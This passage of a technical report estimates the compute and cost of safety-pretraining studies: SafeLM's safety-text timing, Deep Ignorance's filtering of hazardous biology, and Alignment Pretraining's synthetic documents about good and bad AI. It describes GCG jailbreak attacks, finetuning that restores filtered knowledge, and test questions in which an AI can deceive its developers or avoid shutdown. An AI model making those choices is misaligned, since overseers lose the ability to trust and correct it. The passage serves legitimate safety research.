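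The eight training runs and the data work together took an estimated 37,000 to 46,000 reference H100-hours, or about $100,000 to $220,000. The data work makes up only 8% to 24% of that total because several models used the same scores and rewritten pages. In a study with only two training runs, the data work could easily cost more than the training.

Using a smaller scorer would save most of the scoring time. In the team's comparison, combining Qwen with the small classifier gave the strictest filter, but the larger of the small classifiers were better at assigning the right score overall. The classifier the team released has about 430 million parameters and could score 600 billion tokens in under 400 reference H100-hours. Alternatively, a filter that needs little computing time could check every page and pass only the suspicious ones to a large model, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did.

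Later teams can avoid most of this computing time because the scored pages, rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral-education texts are free to download, as are the classifier and the tests for base models. Comparing raw text with the full safety mixture then takes only two runs, or about 8,600 reference H100-hours. A team would have to write some of the training setup itself, because in October 2025 the project page by Maini and colleagues still listed the training code as forthcoming.

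### When should the safety text begin?

The 2025 study included safety material in the training text from the start. Sam and colleagues tested whether introducing it later would work better. They first trained their models only on pages that had scored 0, then switched to the full safety mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never switched. They tested the mixture with and without warning markers.

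The best start time depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the one that never switched was the least safe. The pattern was similar after post-training. After finetuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

With SafeBeam, by contrast, starting the safety text at the beginning of training worked best, both before and after finetuning. The method depends on the model's ability to predict the warning marker, and a model that has seen the marker throughout training has had more training at predicting it. The models' internal activations support this explanation. The earlier the safety text began, the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe passages using the activations alone, and the effect was strongest with markers.

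The team also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. Models using SafeBeam resisted these attacks much better if the safety text had started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining than if it had been there from the beginning. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for the model that never switched. Most of the variation came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score fell from 12.7% for the earliest start to about 6% for the two latest. Rewritten pages may help on this test because they keep facts that are lost when a model trains only on safe pages. The models that started earlier were also slightly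 more willing to answer harmless requests, except with SafeBeam, which made them refuse slightly more often.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to timing. A model that switches to the safety mixture at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for one that starts with it, so start time and amount change together. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer. That rules out steady improvement with more safety text, but not an ideal amount somewhere in the middle, which would produce the same pattern whatever the timing. A team could separate the two by training one more model, with the same amount of safety text as the 20% model spread evenly over the whole run.

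Small differences between neighbouring start times may also be due to chance, because there seems to be only one pretrained model for each start time and mixture. The charts show variation over five seeds, and one caption refers to five training runs, but the appendix indicates that the team repeatedly sampled responses from the same model and repeatedly trained small classifiers on its activations. This takes much less computing time than pretraining every model five times.

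### Sharing one run between start times

Timing studies offer a saving that most pretraining comparisons don't. Until the switch, every model reads the same safe-only text, so there is no need to train that part more than once. A team can train the safe-only model to the end, save copies at 120 billion and 360 billion tokens, and continue each copy on the safety mixture. The training then adds up as follows:

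- The safe-only model reads 600 billion tokens.
- The model that starts with the safety mixture shares nothing and reads another 600 billion.
- The copy saved at 20% reads 480 billion more.
- The copy saved at 60% reads 240 billion more.

That makes 1,920 billion tokens, compared with 2,400 billion for four separate runs, a saving of a fifth. With two forms of the mixture the saving is slightly larger, because all the branches come from the same safe-only run. The full design has seven distinct models, as the one that never switches is the same in both sets. The hours below are estimates at the reference rate:

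| Design | Separate runs | Branching from a shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Four start times, one mixture | 2,400 billion tokens, 17,200 H100-hours | 1,920 billion tokens, 13,800 H100-hours |
| Four start times, two mixtures | 4,200 billion tokens, 30,100 H100-hours | 3,240 billion tokens, 23,200 H100-hours |

Sam and colleagues don't mention branching. The six to seven days they report for each variant is about what a full run takes on 32 H100s, so they probably trained each one from the beginning. The two models that start at 0% and the one that never switches closely match models from the 2025 study, so the team may have saved time by reusing those, though they don't report doing so. Reusing models for all three would have left four to train. If the team had also kept the right intermediate copies of the 2025 safe-only model, those four would have needed only 1,440 billion tokens, or about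 10,300 reference H100-hours.

Branching requires little preparation. Each saved copy must include the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters, which takes about 20 gigabytes for a model of this size. The learning rate can follow the same schedule in every branch, since all the models end training at 600 billion tokens.

Branches from one run are also easier to compare, because they have no random differences from before the switch. But they share any peculiarity of that run, so a result might not hold for a different starting point. Branching saves 960 billion tokens in the two-mixture design, enough to train a second safe-only model from a new seed and continue one copy of it from the 60% mark.

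## Deep Ignorance: filtering hazardous biology from 6.9-billion-parameter models

Maini and colleagues found that removing all unsafe text left a model slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead used removal to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Kyle O'Brien led the pretraining, and Stephen Casper led the attempts to break the models. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, four times the size of SafeLM, on text with most of the hazardous biology removed.

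The study was mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a user can undo the refusals with a little finetuning. If the model never learned the subject, the user has to find the material and train the model on it.

O'Brien and colleagues also reported their computing in unusual detail. They gave the speed of the chips, the GPU-hours for one run, the amount of computation used for filtering and the value of the contract that paid for the training. They calculated that one run took 15,632 H100-hours, about three times as many as a SafeLM run.

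### A blocklist followed by a classifier

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on higher-quality text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers. For the filtered models, a little of the remaining text was repeated to reach the same total.

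The filter worked in two steps:

1. **Blocklist:** A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, had picked them out of scientific papers that biosecurity researchers had labelled as hazardous, and the team dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms passed.
2. **Classifier:** ModernBERT-Large, a model of about 395 million parameters that classifies text but can't write it, read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

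Searching for the blocklist's fixed terms needs no GPU, and about 90% of documents never reached the classifier. On a mixed test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The team compared filters of several strengths. The strictest used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of annealing documents. Adding the classifier reduced the share of annealing documents removed to about 5%. A lenient version, which removed a document only if the classifier's confidence was fairly high, filtered out 0.9% of pretraining documents and 2.0% of annealing documents.

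### What the filtered models knew

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that would help someone misuse biology. The questions are a proxy, and the facts they cover aren't dangerous in themselves. A model can also easily beat random guessing without any knowledge of biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

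To get around this, the team removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. It also made a second version that hides the options from the model and checks which answer the model rates most probable. The benchmark table on the page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model covers both versions and four general tests: MMLU, the exam used for SafeLM, and three tests of common sense and reading.

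| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |
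| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The best filters bring the hazard score close to random guessing, as EleutherAI says, but only when the answer options are hidden. When the model can see the options, the filters remove about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The team suspects that the models still learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

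Filtering hardly changed general ability. Some filtered models have a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also changed a lot for reasons other than filtering. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% during annealing alone.

The team trained only one model for each combination of filters, so it couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs. The drop in hazardous knowledge is still convincing because it appears in all five filtered models. The differences among those five are mostly a point or two and could easily be due to chance.

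A study like this needs a minimum amount of computing time, because the unfiltered model must learn enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 550 billion tokens, partly for financial reasons, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a 2023 guide to the computing requirements of training, advises against using fewer than 200 billion tokens because the resulting models are usually poor. Training on 200 billion tokens would have taken about 5,700 H100-hours, but the unfiltered model might have known too little biology to show the filter's effect.

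### Resistance to further finetuning

The team then tried to teach the models the filtered-out biology by finetuning them on about 300 million tokens of papers labelled hazardous. The finetuning ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 3,000 or fewer in the earlier studies the team surveyed. Every model's hazard score rose, but the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one.

For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when a hazardous subject comes up. Before any finetuning, it suppressed hazardous answers about as well as filtering did. A small amount of finetuning on the papers restored the knowledge, as did finetuning on harmless Wikipedia articles. Finetuning on the Wikipedia articles did not affect the filtered models' scores.

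EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness, since any model would eventually learn the subject from enough good data. Ten thousand steps is also little training in absolute terms, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The team expects data to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP questions and papers cost their makers more than $200,000, and they cover only a harmless proxy for the hazardous knowledge.

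Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood finetuning and a supplied passage together.

These results look inconsistent with SafeLM's, where removing text didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. They tested two of the SafeLM models and found that the filtered one resisted finetuning only slightly better and was more easily misled by examples in its prompt. The explanation is plausible, but the models being compared differ in size and were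 given different kinds of tests.

### The accounting for one run

The team's calculation for one run starts with the number of operations:

C = 8.32PD = 8.32 × 6.86 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^11 ≈ 3.14 × 10^22 FLOPs

P is the number of parameters, which earlier sections called N, and D is the number of tokens. Each H100 averaged 558 teraFLOP/s, with almost no variation between runs. Dividing the number of operations by this speed gives 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on the team's cluster of 128 H100s.

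The explanation of the formula gives 2PD for the forward pass and 2PD for the backward pass, which add up to 4PD, not the 6PD in the same paragraph. The backward pass should be 4PD, as stated in the EleutherAI guide mentioned above, which shares two authors with *Deep Ignorance*. The error doesn't affect the GPU-hours, since the team used 8.32.

### Where the 8.32 comes from

The team says it found the multiplier empirically and attributes it mainly to activation checkpointing, along with other factors that it doesn't list. Checkpointing can raise the multiplier only from 6 to 8. A formula from Narayanan and colleagues' *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) accounts for the rest. For each token, it gives

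96lh²(1 + s/6h + V/16lh)

where l is the number of layers, h is the width of the model, s is the length of the text and V is the size of the vocabulary.

The 96 is the sum of the operations in three passes, in units of h² per token for each layer. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, so its forward pass takes 24h² operations per token, the backward pass takes 48h², and the repeated forward pass takes another 24h². The term s/6h adds attention, and V/16lh adds the output table. A FLOP-counting script on GitHub uses the same method and adds a forward pass whenever checkpointing is on.

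The paper gives 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and texts of 2,048 tokens. The vocabulary size is 50,432, according to a copy of the code for GPT-NeoX, an earlier EleutherAI model with the same tokenizer, on CoCalc. With these values, s/6h is 0.083 and V/16lh is 0.024, and the total divides as follows:

| Part of the model | Billion FLOPs per token | FLOPs per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices in the layers, including the repeated pass | 51.54 | 7.51 |
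| Attention, including the repeated pass | 4.29 | 0.63 |
| Output table | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| Total | 57.07 | 8.32 |

The layers contribute 7.51 rather than 8 because the two vocabulary tables hold 6% of the parameters. The output table isn't part of the repeated pass.

An exact match to three digits suggests that 8.32 came from the training software's formula and not from a measurement. The 558 teraFLOP/s probably did as well, since training software usually counts the tokens it processes each second and multiplies by a formula like this one. If so, the team measured about 9,800 tokens per second on each H100, and the 15,632 hours follow directly from that. Any error in the multiplier would change the operation count and the teraFLOP/s by the same factor, so it would not affect the hours.

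### Why the utilisation was 41%, not 56%

O'Brien and colleagues divide 558 by the H100's peak of 989 and report an MFU of 0.56. But the 558 includes the repeated forward pass, so this figure is the HFU. Counting only the necessary 6PD gives an MFU of about 0.41:

| Operations counted | Per parameter per token | Share of H100 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD only (MFU) | 6.00 | 41% |
| Attention and output table counted exactly, no repeated pass | 6.29 | 43% |
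| The same, with the repeated pass (HFU) | 8.32 | 56% |

If someone planning a similar run put 56% into the GPU-hour formula with 6PD, they would get about 11,300 hours, 28% below the team's figure. The report's reference rate of 40% gives 15,900 hours, within 2% of that figure.

Older throughput figures need the same correction. Narayanan and colleagues reached 163 teraFLOP/s per A100 on a trillion-parameter model, or 52% of the peak, but their count also includes a repeated forward pass. Without it, the MFU was about 39%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* corrects for this by converting the published speed back into time per training step and calculating MFU from that.

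A rough estimate using EleutherAI's activation formulas suggests that the team could not have avoided the repeated pass while processing 16 texts at once on each chip. Each step used 2,048 texts across 128 chips, which is 16 per chip. Storing all the activations for 16 texts would take about 490 gigabytes, and storing everything except the large intermediate results of attention would take 146 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With full checkpointing, the activations take only 9 gigabytes.

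A chip can also process its 16 texts in smaller groups and add up the results. Groups of four would need about 37 gigabytes for activations, plus 28 to 42 for the parameters and the adjustments to them, so they would barely fit in the chip's memory. If the hardware ran at the same speed, dropping the repeated pass would save about 3,800 H100-hours per run, or 24%. But smaller groups keep the chip less busy, so the real saving would be lower and might disappear. In tests by Narayanan and colleagues on a much larger model, checkpointing slowed training by up to a third at small batch sizes, but it allowed larger batches that ran up to twice as fast as anything possible without it. Much of that gain came from splitting the model's layers across chips, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model doesn't require. A trial of an hour or so with each setting would show which is faster.

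### Sharing one pretraining stage between several models

EleutherAI released 18 models but needed fewer than 18 runs. Four were saved after 500 billion tokens, one for each pretraining filter. Eight more came from putting those four through different annealing stages. The last six are copies of finished models with circuit breaking added, which takes little computing time.

At the team's speed, a pretraining stage takes about 14,200 H100-hours and an annealing stage about 1,420. The estimates below assume that every stage ran once at full length:

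| Pretraining filter | Annealing stages | H100-hours with sharing | H100-hours as separate full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Lenient | 1 | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Blocklist and classifier | 2 | 17,100 | 31,300 |
| Blocklist only | 4 | 19,900 | 62,500 |
| Total | 8 | 68,200 | 125,100 |

Sharing pretraining runs between models saved 45% of the computing time. Branching would save about a fifth in the timing study by Sam and colleagues. The saving is larger here because the models separate only in the last eleventh of training. Branching is also simpler here because the learning rate restarts for annealing, so every branch begins from a finished pretraining stage.

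The count of eight annealing stages depends on when the team trained two of the models on synthetic papers full of false biology, which it hoped would make the subject harder to learn later. The paper describes mixing the false papers into the annealing text, but the model page lists them under post-training. If the team added them in a short finetuning stage after annealing, there were only six annealing stages and the total falls to about 65,400 hours.

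The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on hazard questions. With a shared pretraining stage, testing two versions of the idea took about 2,800 H100-hours. Two complete runs would have taken 31,300, and a team with a fixed budget would have been much less likely to try the idea if it needed that much computing time.

No released model combines unfiltered pretraining with filtered annealing, so the study doesn't show whether filtering only the final, more scientific stage would be enough. Training such a model would have taken only about 1,420 H100-hours, or $3,800 to $6,800 at the rental prices assumed earlier. Filtering the last stage alone probably wouldn't be enough, because before annealing began, the unfiltered model already scored 38% on the multiple-choice questions and 36% with the options hidden. But if it were enough,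 developers could skip filtering most of their text.

Other researchers can still run this comparison because the model saved after unfiltered pretraining is public. Tice and colleagues reused one of the suite's unfiltered checkpoints in *Alignment Pretraining*. The release includes 101 checkpoints from each pretraining stage and 11 from most annealing stages. EleutherAI was still uploading the optimizer states when it wrote the model page, and a team would need them to resume training smoothly from the middle of a stage.

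### What the $476,000 contract paid for

Deep Ignorance states that all the project's pretraining ran under a $476,000 compute contract. Dividing that amount by the 68,200 H100-hours estimated for the released models gives about $7 per H100-hour.

This is well above the AWS rate of $3.93 in March 2025, a few months before the paper came out. The team is unlikely to have paid $7. More likely, the contract covered many hours that produced no released model.

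At $3.93 per H100-hour, the contract would have covered about 121,000 hours, and the released models would account for 56% of them. The remaining 53,000 hours would equal more than three full runs. At the $2.70 to $4.80 per hour assumed for other studies, the released models' share would be between 39% and 69%.

The team doesn't explain the gap, so the reasons can only be inferred:

- **Hardware faults:** The acknowledgements thank Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs, for its help whenever the cluster had hardware problems during pretraining. A fault on one server can stop all 128 chips, and the work since the last checkpoint is lost.
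- **Idle time:** A fixed-term contract charges for every hour, whether or not the chips are busy. The released stages would take 22 days if they ran one after another without a break. At $3.93 an hour, the contract would have lasted 39 days.
- **Tests and abandoned runs:** The team had to set up its software for a new cluster and may have trained models that it didn't release. A large search for good settings is less likely, because the paper says there was almost no tuning.
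- **Other charges:** The price may have included storage, networking and support.

The gap excludes two large pieces of work. Filter development used GPUs donated by CoreWeave, a cloud company, and the finetuning tests ran on Isambard, a British research cluster. Each test took 17 hours on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. If all eleven models in the main experiments went through four tests on hazardous papers and four on harmless text, the tests took about 3,000 H200-hours in total, or a fifth of a training run.

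The contract is therefore a better guide to the price of a whole study than the GPU-hours of its released models. A budget based on 68,200 hours at $3.93 each would have been $268,000, but the project's pretraining cost 78% more.

### Two measures of the filtering

Deep Ignorance reports that building the filter and applying it to both stages took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83% of the operations in one training run. About two thirds of this went into preparation, in which Llama 3.3 70B labelled documents and wrote extra examples for training the classifier. Running the classifier over the suspicious pretraining documents took 6.92 × 10^19 FLOPs, about a quarter of the total.

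But the filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. Those 2,880 GPU-hours would cost $7,800 to $13,800 at the assumed prices, and they equal 18% of the GPU-hours in a training run. This share is more than twenty times the filter's share of operations because the chips were mostly idle. Even if all the filter's operations took place in those 36 hours, the chips ran at only 2.6% of their peak speed. If the time covered just the pretraining documents, they ran at 0.7%.

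The speed is probably low because a small classifier gives an H100 little to do, and the GPU has to wait while CPUs load documents and split long ones. The search for blocked terms runs entirely on CPUs, so any GPU on the same rented server sits idle during the search. A FLOP count omits this idle time and CPU work, but cloud companies charge for both. A team could cut the cost by searching for the terms on cheap servers without GPUs, then renting a few GPUs only for the documents that remain.

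The blocklist saved a lot of computation. Running ModernBERT on all 500 billion tokens would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly six times as many as running it only on the documents the blocklist flagged. If it had run as slowly on the full dataset as it seems to have run on the flagged documents, the scan might have taken as many GPU-hours as training the model. Screening every document with Llama 3.3 70B would have taken around 49,000 reference H100-hours, equivalent to three training runs.

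The 2,880 hours of filtering equal about 4% of the training time for the whole suite. If the released unfiltered model already contains enough knowledge of a different subject, such as hazardous chemistry, a team that wanted to filter out that subject could use the model for comparison and train only one new model. Filtering and training would then take about 18,500 H100-hours, or $50,000 to $89,000.

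## Alignment Pretraining: changing what 6.9-billion-parameter models read about AI

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* changed a model's knowledge. Tice and colleagues, again including Kyle O'Brien, used models of the same size and almost the same training setup to test whether pretraining text also changes a model's behavior. The web has many stories, essays and research papers about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model told to act as an AI assistant may predict that it will behave like the AIs described in its pretraining text. The team calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

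The four main models took roughly 62,000 GPU-hours, and all the models in the paper took an estimated 94,000. About 40 hours of extra training on an existing model produced most of the same effect on the paper's main test.

### Four models with different text about AI

Each model read 500 billion tokens of web pages from DCLM, then about 50 billion in midtraining, the late stage that the *Deep Ignorance* team called annealing. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

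- **Unfiltered:** This model read ordinary web text. The team reused a pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance* and ran only the midtraining.
- **Filtered:** A keyword search removed documents that named AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional villains such as Skynet. It also removed those that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". The search flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap.
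- **Bad-AI text added:** The team added about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI chooses a harmful action, to the unfiltered text.
- **Good-AI text added:** The team added the same amount of synthetic text, but here the AI chooses the responsible action.

The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each one explained what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

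The team tested the models on 4,174 questions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these questions, 2,671 are based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents cover the same scenarios. The other 1,503 are based on a textbook, and the team wrote no synthetic documents for them.

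The percentages below are the shares of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The figures for post-trained models come from tests without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
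|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad-AI text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good-AI text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Post-training narrowed the gap between the good-AI model and the unfiltered one only to about 20 points. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap on the article questions was 25 points (9% for the good-AI model and 34% for the unfiltered one).

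The evidence that bad examples do lasting harm is much weaker. They raised misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the bad-AI model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct behaviour more easily when a model has already read a lot about it.

Training on good-AI text slightly reduced general ability. The good-AI model averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, the largest drop among the variants. Scores on two of the tests, which cover simple science questions and physical common sense, fell by 11 points each. Scores on the physical test ranged from 54% to 69% across all the variants without a clear pattern, so chance may explain part of the loss.

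### How much the questions can show

A model's choice between two written options shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do in a long task with real tools. Models of this size can't handle such tasks. The team chose to train several weak models instead of fewer, stronger ones so that it could compare more kinds of text in the same computing time.

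A more serious problem is that the training text matches the test. For each article question, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the right choice. The team answers this objection with the textbook questions, where the fall from 40% to 6% rules out simple memorisation of scenarios. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format and on overlapping themes, so the textbook questions test new scenarios more than new kinds of behaviour.

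Two further experiments suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Fiction with kind, dependable AI characters worked much less well in midtraining than the targeted documents. The team also finetuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). This happened in all four models, and the text about good AI gave no meaningful protection.

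The unfiltered model may also be a slightly unfair baseline, because it had the strongest tendency to favour an answer based on its position. The team averaged scores over both answer orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and a tendency in that direction pulls the baseline's score towards 50%. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, but it could account for some of the smaller difference between filtered and unfiltered text.

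The team trained only one model on each version of the text. Training a second set of all four models would have taken about 80,000 GPU-hours, because the new baseline would have needed its own pretraining.

Ordinary training can also produce a low misalignment score. The team tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose post-training recipe they had copied without the reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 made misaligned choices on 15% of the article questions, close to the good-AI model's 13%. The comparison is loose because OLMo 3 is much more capable, but it leaves open how much good-AI text would add to a fuller training process.

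The effect survived further training on harmless material. The team finetuned its post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' rates of misaligned choices barely changed. Tice and colleagues had reported in a December 2025 draft that this kind of finetuning pushed models back towards their behaviour before post-training, but they withdrew that finding after the longer test.

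### Why one run took 20,000 hours

Tice and colleagues report that a complete run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over three days on 256 GH200s. The GH200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, and the *Deep Ignorance* team reported 15,632 H100-hours for almost the same amount of text.

Most of the difference comes from speed. Each chip averaged 449 teraFLOP/s, compared with 558 in the earlier study. At the lower speed, the earlier run would have taken:

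15,632 × 558 ÷ 449 ≈ 19,400 GPU-hours

Three differences can account for the remaining 600 hours or so. The total includes post-training, the synthetic documents add 1% to the text, and midtraining used texts of 16,384 tokens instead of 2,048, so the attention step requires more computation.

The paper doesn't explain the lower speed. One likely reason is that the team spread the same 4.2 million tokens per training step over 256 chips instead of 128, so each chip did half as much work before exchanging results with the others. With more chips, each model finished training sooner but probably used more GPU-hours in total.

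The paper gives a utilisation of 0.57, measured against the roughly 790 teraFLOP/s that chips can achieve in practice. Against their peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, 449 teraFLOP/s is 45%. If the 449 figure includes the repeated forward pass, as the earlier study's did, the MFU was about 33%.

The team puts the cost of one model at $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU-hour. The same model would cost $54,000 to $96,000 at the rental prices assumed earlier. The team's figure is notional because supporters provided the computing time. The acknowledgements list Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs the public machine Isambard-AI.

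### What the whole study took

The main comparison needed only three complete runs and one midtraining stage because the baseline's pretraining already existed. The paper includes nine more models, one trained from scratch on filtered text with good-AI documents and eight that start from existing models.

The estimates below use 2,000 GPU-hours for a midtraining stage. Scaling by its share of the tokens gives about 1,800, and the longer texts add some more. Post-training adds about 250 GPU-hours per model, mostly for finetuning on 4 billion tokens of conversations. The rest is for training on pairs of better and worse answers, which took five hours on six of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

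| Part of the study | Models | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models trained from scratch (reported) | 3 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Baseline: midtraining and post-training | 1 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Filtered text with good-AI documents throughout | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Synthetic text in midtraining only | 3 | 2,250 | 6,750 |
| Synthetic text after midtraining | 3 | 290 | 870 |
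| Midtraining on fiction | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 13 | | about 94,000 |

At the assumed rental prices, the main comparison would cost $168,000 to $299,000, and all 13 models would cost $253,000 to $451,000. Training every model from scratch would have taken about 260,000 GPU-hours, so reusing checkpoints saved nearly two thirds of those hours.

The total leaves out failed runs and setup tests, which the paper doesn't list, and the later finetuning experiments, which probably took a few hundred hours at most. The models in the December draft had synthetic text only in midtraining and gave somewhat different results. If the team trained them separately, that training adds several thousand hours.

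The keyword filter needed no GPU, but the study also required 11 billion tokens of synthetic text. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly the first billion, using discounted batch services from OpenAI and Google. They don't report a cost for the other 10 billion. Most of those tokens probably came from the four open models they list, which have 12 to 32 billion parameters.

Writing 10 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOPs with a 12-billion-parameter model and 6.4 × 10^20 with a 32-billion-parameter model. At 10% utilisation, that is 670 to 1,800 H100-hours, or $1,800 to $8,600. At the price of the first billion tokens, all 10 billion would have cost $5,000. Some of the open models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could multiply the hours. Even so, the synthetic text probably cost much less than one training run, and other researchers can download it for free.

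### Adding the text only at the end

The team also tested whether the synthetic text has to be included from the start of training. In one version, they added 500 million tokens of it only during midtraining, the last 9% of the training text. In another, they took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining.

Both versions used less than a tenth as much synthetic text as the full run. The results below are for good-AI text and the article questions. The hours are estimates that exclude post-training.

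| When the model read the good-AI text | GPU-hours | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 20,000 | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 2,000 | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| After midtraining | 40 | 1% | 15% | 9% |

After post-training, the 40-hour version kept about 91% of the full run's improvement without a system prompt and nearly all of it with one. Midtraining alone kept 49% without a system prompt and 81% with one, so Tice and colleagues' statement that midtraining captures most of the benefit is true with a system prompt but falls just short without one. The 40-hour version is stronger evidence for late training.

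However, it lacks a control. The baseline wasn't trained on the extra billion tokens, so some of the change could come from the additional training itself. Training a copy of the baseline on a billion tokens of ordinary midtraining text would have shown whether it did, and would have taken another 40 GPU-hours.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) mentions a strong effect from only 0.1% synthetic text. That figure matches these late versions, in which 500 million synthetic tokens make up about 0.09% of the training text. The models trained on synthetic text throughout had ten times that share.

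A team could now run a comparison with a proper control by training two copies of the released baseline, one on good-AI text and one on ordinary text. This would take about 580 GPU-hours including post-training, or $1,600 to $2,800.

Late training can't replace full training for every question, though, because the two gave opposite results with bad-AI text. Models that read this text only late made misaligned choices 45% to 46% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the baseline and 27% for the model that read it throughout. A team that ran only the late training to save computing time would have concluded that bad examples do lasting harm, while the full run suggests the opposite.

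Filtering also needs a full training run, since the text has to be missing from the start. As with other runs that branch from one checkpoint, the results may depend on that checkpoint.

### Larger models and harder tests

Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the study, has since moved away from training models from scratch. It says midtraining "can do the job" and lets it work with larger, more capable open models. It now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, which uses only 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. By the 6ND rule, training the model on a billion tokens takes about 50 reference H100-hours. The real figure would be higher because the model has to be split across many chips, but still tiny compared with pretraining.

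More capable models can also be given more realistic tests, and the effect has been less convincing on those. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak (who led the 2023 study of human feedback) and colleagues tried the synthetic documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of text about good AIs and another on the same amount about bad AIs, and left a third unchanged. All three then received reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

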